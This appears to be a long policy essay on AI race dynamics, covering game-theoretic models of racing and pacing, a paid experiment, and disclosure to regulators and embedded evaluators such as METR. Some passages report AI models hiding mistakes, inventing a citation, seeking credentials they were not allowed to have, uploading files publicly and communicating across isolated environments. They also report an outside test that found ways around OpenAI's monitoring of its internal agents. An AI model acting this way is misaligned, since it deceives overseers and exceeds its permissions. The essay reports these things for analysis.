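| **Public information** | The space race: high risk | Countries that joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty: low risk |

Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave low priority to launching an American satellite quickly. He reversed that decision after the Soviet success showed that the United States was behind. An American launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded the next month. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to start programmes of their own.

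These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose cases that fit, and each has other possible explanations. South Africa's neighbours had little ability to build nuclear weapons, so they might not have raced even if they had known about its programme. The missile gap arose partly from Soviet boasts, so it is better evidence against false information than against secrecy in general.

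### Is the AI race decisive?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology gets closer and researchers understand what it will take to finish. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Extra money might have achieved nothing, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It spent heavily on the bomb and later went ahead with the first test despite lingering fears that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

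Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. So far, small leads don't seem to have been very decisive, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another. If one company releases a better model in March, its rivals can still attract customers with models released in June. Under these conditions, publishing capabilities might reduce risk by showing distant followers that they have little chance of catching up soon.

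This could change if companies come to believe that the first to automate AI research will pull ahead permanently. A lead of a few weeks would then seem much more important, and a company that discovered a rival was close might abandon its precautions. Predictable gains from pretraining would also make the race more decisive if the company with the most compute could be fairly sure of winning.

The danger depends on how decisive the competitors think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous even if they are wrong. Their example in 2023 was the excitement about language models, which looks better founded now, but the warning still applies to announcements that imply a company has almost won.

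Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped Armstrong's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Several AI companies use powerful models, so a company in second or third place can also do harm. In simulations and formal results under all three information conditions, the risk rose as the loser's safety level became more important. Each state's precautions slowed only that state, but some of their benefit depended on what its rival did.

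### An experiment with paid participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company and competed against one other person.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

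A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

If both players always chose Safe, each could expect to earn 59 units. The last column below shows what each could expect if both always chose Unsafe:

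| Maximum setback risk | Participants analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 units |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 units |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 units |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time even in the 90% version, where both players would have done far better by cooperating. The prize made Unsafe tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once would win the full 100 units with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

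Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would act more safely in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and that people's general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, but 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After the researchers accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant.

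The clearest pattern was that players responded to what their rival had just done. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. After both had chosen Unsafe, there was weak evidence that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed,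 so another experiment needs to confirm them.

### Would it help to hide that someone is behind?

The experiment doesn't answer this question, because all participants could see both players' progress throughout the race. We can compare players who knew they were behind with players who knew they were ahead, but we can't compare either group with players who didn't know their position. A player who can't see a rival's position might relax, or might fear being behind and choose Unsafe as a precaution. To find out, researchers could repeat the experiment and hide the rival's progress from half the pairs.

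The game was also highly decisive, since a lead of half a step won the whole prize. Emery-Xu's model predicts that public information is most likely to do harm in this kind of race. Even if a new experiment found that hiding positions made people safer, the result might not apply to a market where the second-best company still makes money.

Players could also see each other's choices, which seem to have mattered more than their positions. If the pattern is causal, a company could become more careful when it sees that a rival has been careful, and less careful when it sees that a rival has cut corners. This fits Askell's argument for sharing evidence of responsible conduct, which a company can do without revealing how close its next model is to completion. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the game, so their analysis can't isolate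 the effect of a rival's last move.

The stakes were very different from those of a real AI race. Participants received £2 for taking part and at most £5 more. A setback hurt only the person who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and the public. People might be much more careful with lives than with a few pounds. On the other hand, executives may stand to gain billions and feel pressure from investors. The experiment shows that competition can lead people to take risks that leave both sides worse off, but not how often companies would do so.

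### Assumptions that could change the answer

In both mathematical models, competitors choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Real companies can slow down, see whether a rival does too, and speed up again if it doesn't. Information may be more useful in such a race because it allows companies to reward restraint, which is why models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) let competitors adjust over time.

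The models also treat the information as something competitors either have or lack, but a company can decide what to publish. According to the economic studies reviewed in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a company may reveal its progress to show its strength or persuade cautious competitors to drop out. A company with a large lead therefore has a reason to advertise it, while one that is barely ahead may prefer to say nothing. If rivals understand this, they may take silence as a sign that the race is close. A rule requiring every company to report would remove that clue, but would also reveal the close races in which Armstrong's model predicts the greatest danger.

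Competitors in these models agree on what winning is worth and how bad a disaster would be, but real governments and companies may not. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competition between countries, the leader and the laggard each stop racing if they expect enough harm from losing control of AI. If both expect extreme harm, the leader loses little by being careful and the laggard sees racing as suicidal. In other cases, the leader would pause but the laggard would still try to close the gap. Evidence about the danger could then change the laggard's behaviour more than evidence about its position in the race.

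In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of competitors, they race even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off on average. They would be better off if everyone stopped, but none can prevent the others from continuing. Telling them their exact positions in the race wouldn't solve this problem.

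Neither Armstrong's model nor Emery-Xu's allows a follower to learn anything that improves its capability. When information is public in these models, everyone can see the gap, but its size doesn't change. This is closest to a company publishing its progress but not its methods. If it also published its methods, its followers could catch up, and we can estimate the effect on safety with Armstrong's formula. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader whose advantage shrank from 0.6 to 0.4 would have to reduce its safety level from 0.75 to 0.5. The effect would be smaller if followers already knew the methods or lacked the chips to use them.

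## Can companies slow down together if they cannot see each other's progress?

A company that can watch its rivals can slow down on condition that they do too, an option that the single-choice models leave out. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause as well. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but thought it very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". By "they", Amodei meant geopolitical adversaries, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, both men think slowing down would probably be better for everyone.

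The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia wrote two papers in 2026 about when companies could slow down together without a government forcing them. *Racing to Ruin* starts from the Davos remarks and studies companies that can only stop for good. In the later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down, pause and speed up again, which is closer to what Hassabis and Amodei were discussing. Fudenberg and Koh think their models of companies may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

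### Racing and pacing

The later model has two companies. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A company that races for a year gains one unit of capability. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed $g$, which is slower than racing. The threshold resembles the limits that Pachocki proposed, except that it rises on its own.

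There is no risk while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A pause leaves the leader with the dangerous model, so the risk continues until safety research catches up.

A company with capability $A_i$, whose rival has capability $A_j$, earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}.$$

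A company's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate $\beta$, so both companies earn more if they advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, companies that are level advance together along the threshold at speed $g$, and a company that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

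Suppose that companies discount future profits at 10% a year ($r = 0.10$), that $\alpha - \beta = 0.04$, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing company ($g = 0.5$). Above the threshold, a disaster strikes at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$. If both companies start on the threshold and pace, their profits grow by 2% a year without risk. Measured in years of current profit, this is worth

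$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{0.10-0.02} = 12.5.$$

If both race, their profits grow by 4% a year until a disaster ends them, which is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} = \frac{1}{0.06+\lambda}.$$

Racing and pacing are equally good when $\lambda$ is 0.02, because a disaster risk of about 2% a year cancels the two percentage points of annual growth that racing adds. At higher risks, both companies do better by pacing.

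Each company might still be tempted to race alone. Take $\alpha = 0.08$, $\beta = 0.04$ and a disaster rate of 3% a year. A company that races for a year gains half a unit more capability than one that paces, so each extra unit comes with about a 6% risk of disaster. That risk is worth taking if only one company gains the unit, because its profits rise by about 8%, but not if both do, because their profits then rise by only about 4%.

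| Disaster rate per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which pattern can last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Either |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.1 | Pacing only |

Racing or pacing can last if neither company could gain by changing its behaviour alone. With these numbers, either can last when the disaster rate is between 2% and 4%. Both companies would prefer pacing in that range, but a company that expects its rival to race regardless has no reason to slow down, because the rival would take the lead and the danger would continue. Pacing lasts if each company can see the other speed up and would respond by racing.

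Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the range of disaster rates in which either pattern can last falls to between 1% and 2%, so permanent racing is no longer stable at 3%. This supports sharing safety techniques, as Bostrom recommended, even if a company keeps its other methods secret.

Companies can also wait too long to slow down. In the example with a 3% rate, two companies that are level with each other prefer to pause if they are less than about 1.3 units above the threshold, a gap that safety research would take 2.6 years to close. If they are further above it, both prefer to race, because a long pause would still expose them to much of the danger and they would give up years of growth.

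A very large lead can discourage pacing too. A leader on the threshold that slows down has to let its rival catch up. At a 3% rate, it prefers slowing down to racing only if its lead is worth less than about four years of full-speed development. Bostrom argues that a longer lead leaves more time for safety work, but his leader pauses for a few months and stays in front, while the leader in this model has to give up first place for good. Real leads seem to be much shorter than four years, so Bostrom's case is probably more relevant.

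### When rivals find out late

So far, we have assumed that each company sees the other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers the case where a company's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time $L$ before the company deploys them. A company can then race secretly for that long before its rival notices.

When the rival does notice, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both companies have the same top speed. With $g = 0.5$, nine months of secret racing creates a lasting lead worth four and a half months of full-speed work. If the disaster rate is constant, cheating is worth

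$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

The first part counts profits while the rival is still pacing, and the second counts profits after it starts to race. Both parts begin when the cheating company deploys its first secretly improved model, since profits before then don't depend on whether it cheats. Pacing can last as long as $B(L)$ is no greater than 12.5. The example gives these limits:

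| Disaster rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 2.1% | About 8 months |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8.2 years |
| 4% or more | Any delay |

Kokotajlo guessed that the public learns of a new capability three to nine months after it exists. At a disaster rate of 2.1%, pacing would hold with a three-month delay but not a nine-month one. At 3%, it would hold with either. Hiding progress for this long therefore prevents cooperation only when pacing is barely better than racing.

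That conclusion depends on the rates of profit growth, discounting and disaster. If all three were ten times as high, the limit of 8.2 years would shrink to about ten months. AI companies' fortunes change quickly, so a delay that would be harmless in a slower industry could matter to them.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator. But at every delay they consider, companies can also keep racing, provided each expects the other to race. Seeing a rival's progress therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

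### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, both companies advance at full speed until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when the last company stops. After that, both keep profiting from what they have built.

If companies can immediately see when a rival stops, they never race past the point where the yearly disaster rate equals the growth in profit that a company could expect from continuing alone. At that point, a company would stop if its rival did. Both companies know this, so neither has a reason to go on. The same reasoning works with more than two companies, because each stop leads to the next until the last company stops too.

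For example, suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25% a year. Suppose also that the disaster rate starts at 10% a year and doubles every year.

| | When they stop | Disaster rate at that time | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a binding agreement | 1.3 years | 25% a year | 19% |
| Without one, but with immediate information | 2.3 years | 50% a year | 44% |

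Both companies would like to stop after 1.3 years, when the danger cancels the 25% growth they get from advancing together. But a company deciding alone compares the danger with the 50% it could gain while its rival stands still. Visibility stops the race in this example, but a year later than both companies would like.

If one company stops and its rival learns of this late, the rival pulls ahead in the meantime and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, both companies may race forever because neither finds it worthwhile to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant disaster rate of 1 and a discount rate of 10%. If we measure time in years, that disaster rate means about a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and the companies can race forever only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive.

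With shorter delays, the companies do stop, but each would rather stop second and keep the extra lead. In the same example, stopping second is worth about 1.8 years of profit more than stopping first if news takes six months on average to arrive, and about half a year of profit more if it takes one month. Both companies may therefore wait for the other to stop first and overshoot the limit. When the delay is already short, the maximum expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

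### Why more transparency can make things worse

These results assume that each company knows the other is rational and will stop when stopping pays. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a company that never stops, whatever the danger. How much the companies trust each other then determines what can happen:

- **Low trust:** both companies race until a disaster happens.
- **Medium trust:** they may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects.
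- **High trust:** racing forever is still possible, but its probability has an upper limit that falls as trust increases.

Companies can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news about whether a company has stopped helps the one that stops first, because a willing rival learns of it sooner. But it undermines an agreed date, because each company can keep racing a little longer while it waits for proof that the other has stopped. If proof arrives quickly, a company loses little by waiting, so both wait and the agreement fails.

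Suppose each company thinks there is a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the values from the previous example, a company that stops loses 0.44 years of profit compared with racing if its rival never stops. Since the odds are 11 to 1 against a willing rival, stopping is worthwhile only if it gains at least $11 \times 0.44 \approx 4.8$ years of profit when the rival is willing.

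| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Gain from keeping to an agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.4 | Stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Race until disaster |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 6.5 | One may stop first and the other follow |

If companies see each other's progress three years late, keeping to an agreed stopping date exceeds the 4.8 needed. With a one-year delay, neither keeping to the date nor stopping first does, so better information makes the agreement unworkable without making another way of stopping worthwhile. With a three-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile. When the delay is between about 7 and 27 months, companies with this much trust always race until disaster.

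A rule requiring a single yearly report could therefore do more harm than good, while frequent reports might help. The exact delays shouldn't guide policy, though, because they come from an example that assumes extreme danger. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the trust needed for the high zone at a three-month delay would rise from about 6% to 16%.

Trust can also matter more than faster news. In the three-month case, the chance that two companies willing to slow down race forever is at most 55%. Making the news instantaneous would reduce that limit to about 30%. Keeping the three-month delay but doubling the odds that a rival is willing, from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 6.5, would reduce it to 14%. This favours sharing evidence of responsible conduct, as Askell and colleagues wanted companies to do.

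### More than two companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all close to the frontier, but both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two companies. They extend their upper limit for irreversible stopping to more than two companies, but not their results about delays and trust.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models larger groups. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, while a disaster at any company ruins them all. Gan calculates how much disaster risk a month's delay would have to remove before a company would accept it. With $N$ companies, this hurdle is

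$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's chance of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. Under a single rule for the whole industry, the hurdle would be only $r$, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month.

| Companies | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
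|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, not from an estimate Gan made from evidence, and Gan adjusted the contest so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The direction of the change is the more useful result. With more competitors, each company has more reason to race, because it takes into account a smaller share of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. But if each extra company adds a fixed amount of danger, rather than all of them sharing a fixed total, individual companies may slow down as their number grows.

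Gan also finds that one company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of three companies cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three followed the same rule. This partly explains why Hassabis and Amodei want others to slow down too. But the companies in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so it can't show whether three companies that watch each other would find it harder to sustain pacing than two would.

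Amodei's concern about foreign adversaries also means that governments may have to pay for monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause between two countries in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The agreement can last only if each country's gain from the pause at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to discourage cheating. The shorter the period in which a secret advance could be decisive, the more monitoring the agreement requires. Cooperation may therefore become too expensive before one country has caught up with the other.

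### Danger before deployment

Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress assumes that internal AI models earn nothing and harm nobody until a company deploys them. In 2026, however, unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 in their work.

Racing secretly could be less attractive if internal models are as dangerous as released ones, because the company faces the risk immediately but has to wait for the extra profit. In the worked example, secret racing is then no better than pacing at any delay, as long as the disaster rate is at least 2%. This only deters a company that recognises the danger, and its rival still can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about.

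Early use has the opposite effect. If an internal AI system speeds up a company's research, racing in secret produces a larger lead than the theoretical model accounts for. To tell which effect is stronger, we would need to know how dangerous the internal systems are and how much they speed up research. Outsiders usually don't know either.

All the companies in these models also know how dangerous AI is at each level of capability, whereas real developers disagree about it. If one believes the disaster rate is 1% and another 3%, the first will want to race even if it can see everything its rival does. Publishing capability scores wouldn't settle that disagreement, but publishing evidence about how AI systems fail might narrow it.

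Whether companies can slow down together also depends on what happens after they stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger disappears when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if existing models remain dangerous, a severe but constant risk gives companies no reason to stop, because they face it either way. Only a risk that grows with further development would restrain them. They also note that the upper limit on the race no longer holds if companies can resume after stopping. A rival may then want evidence that a company is still paused, which an announcement on the first day can't provide.

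### Position and know-how

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, as in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's, companies learn about a rival's position but never how to build better AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that sees its rival's internal progress can respond sooner, but its maximum development speed stays the same.

The argument that transparency helps companies slow down together therefore supports disclosing progress. If a company reported its internal models' capabilities every month, and said when it started and stopped large training runs, rivals would have the information that Fudenberg and Koh's models require. Neither of their papers estimates how also publishing methods would affect a slowdown.

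Gan's model of shared know-how is surprisingly favourable to openness. If every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, the companies slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule. No company can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research also advances all the others and increases the danger they share, so each one has to take the full danger into account.

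Gan's argument is compatible with Bostrom's worry about a leader that publishes alone. That leader gives up its head start while its rivals can still get ahead of it, whereas no company in Gan's scenario can gain a private lead. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this ideal. Any delay gives the discoverer a head start, so DeepMind's six-month embargo would restore some of the competition for a private lead even if every paper eventually appeared. Companies also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic companies publish.

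## Can companies tell regulators and auditors what they hide from rivals?

A company can show an unpublished method to an official or auditor who promises to keep it secret. If they keep that promise, a government can plan for the systems that exist, while rivals still have to do their own research. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have passed versions of this compromise, and some AI companies voluntarily do more than these laws require.

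### What European regulators can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to document almost everything that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. They must keep this information in a technical file and hand it over on request to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission, or to the authorities of member states.

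| Information | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Regulators, and companies that build products on the model |
| Training methods and main design choices | Regulators |
| Training compute, training time and energy use | Regulators |
| Sources and selection of training data | Regulators in detail, companies building on the model in less detail, and the public in a summary |

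Companies can still protect trade secrets when they share information with customers. Regulators may request only what they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

The Act also requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to document how they tested them and to report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses such a risk. If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, training GPT-4 took about twice that many.

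These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. But the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, regulators receive the file only if they ask for it, so a company can comply fully while no official knows what its model is like. The Act also mostly covers models on the market and exempts research done before that stage. A model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used but the company had no plans to release, may therefore fall outside the documentation duty.

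### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that companies use internally. Its rule on these models applies to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from this internal use, and officials keep the summaries confidential. The companies must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before they deploy it.

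The public reports cover a model's intended uses, its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They don't have to include the model's architecture, training data or compute. A company may redact trade secrets, or details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

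According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below SB 53's compute threshold, so some of the strongest models on sale may not need a report under the law. Outsiders could check which ones if companies published how much compute they used to train each model, but companies don't have to.

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could make the accusation without confidential information because OpenAI had published its framework.

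New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

California's law leaves a company largely free to decide whether an outsider checks its claims. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but the law is too new to judge how well they work. An auditor can compare a company's published promises with its internal records, but the public benefits only if the auditor can also report any discrepancies.

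### The disclosures of September 2026

Companies have also revealed things that no law required. Scripps News reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost none in February. Anthropic used "leads" to mean that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews the work. Claude was involved in 90% of the company's research and development, and about 30,000 AI agents were working there at any given time.

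OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. In these incidents, its models hid mistakes, invented a citation, sought credentials they weren't allowed to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. The company also introduced a system for tracking and reporting such incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI could publish this information without explaining how they trained their models. But each company chose what to report, so readers couldn't compare their incidents or their progress in automating research. A legal duty to report the same things would have made those comparisons possible.

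### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic wanted evaluators to see this evidence and publish their conclusions.

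Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing the removed information.

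Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because bank inspectors work for the government and a bank can't refuse them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and set the terms.

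Since its promise, OpenAI has allowed at least some narrower outside testing. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for ways around the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. They could report that the system had weaknesses without publishing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

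### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

The best test of confidential disclosure so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR began this work before the embedded evaluators arrived, and under weaker terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the report's findings depended on it.

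METR analysed Anthropic's data over about 11 weeks. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and records of how much the company spent running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with some of the evidence:

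- Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months.

It wasn't confident about the last point, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers also need the missing evidence most on this point. If they could see what might slow Anthropic down, they could judge for themselves whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

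The public version of the report also included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The report came out on 5 November, so the public learned of Models 3 and 4 within about three months of the end of their training.

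In a survey, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast, which suggests a much smaller effect on the company as a whole. Someone who saw only the survey could easily have overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, so it helped that METR could compare the survey with other data.

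McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is Bostrom's argument for secrecy, applied to the causes of progress rather than its pace. From the public version, rivals could still learn that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but not which uses had helped most.

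### A public "no" and a private "maybe"

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

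METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but concealed how close to two that estimate was and how uncertain it was, so a reader would reasonably have thought the company was further from doubling its pace.

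METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider who read only the public report couldn't have known how uncertain this was.

METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it concluded that the company's February report on the same subject didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed questions, among other faults. So an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still criticise it publicly.

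### Leaks and lack of expertise

The more recipients a secret has, the more likely it is to leak. If ten organisations each have an independent 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

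Companies already trust many employees with their methods, and some of those employees later join rivals. Six evaluators using Anthropic's laptops probably add little to the risk of a leak, especially if sensitive files never leave the company's systems. Sending full technical files to several governments would be riskier. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the company, as embedded evaluators do.

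Officials also need the expertise to understand what they read. METR's researchers kept changing their minds about the bottlenecks, even with help from two Anthropic employees who specialised in measuring the acceleration. A regulator who receives a list of parameters and training methods is unlikely to work out alone whether progress will double again.

Governments can hire specialists or pay outside experts, and the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models. But AI companies want the same people and can usually pay more. The evaluator METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money need not be an obstacle for evaluators, but a small state agency may struggle to recruit comparable experts.

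### Trusting a summary

The public can't see the evidence behind METR's conclusions and has to trust them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff didn't fully agree with each other, and the redactions prevented them from publishing more detailed estimates. Readers can't judge which side had the better evidence.

Redactions do less harm when the conclusions don't rest on the missing material. OpenAI also had material removed from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. With the Anthropic report, METR had to warn readers that the missing material had affected the conclusions.

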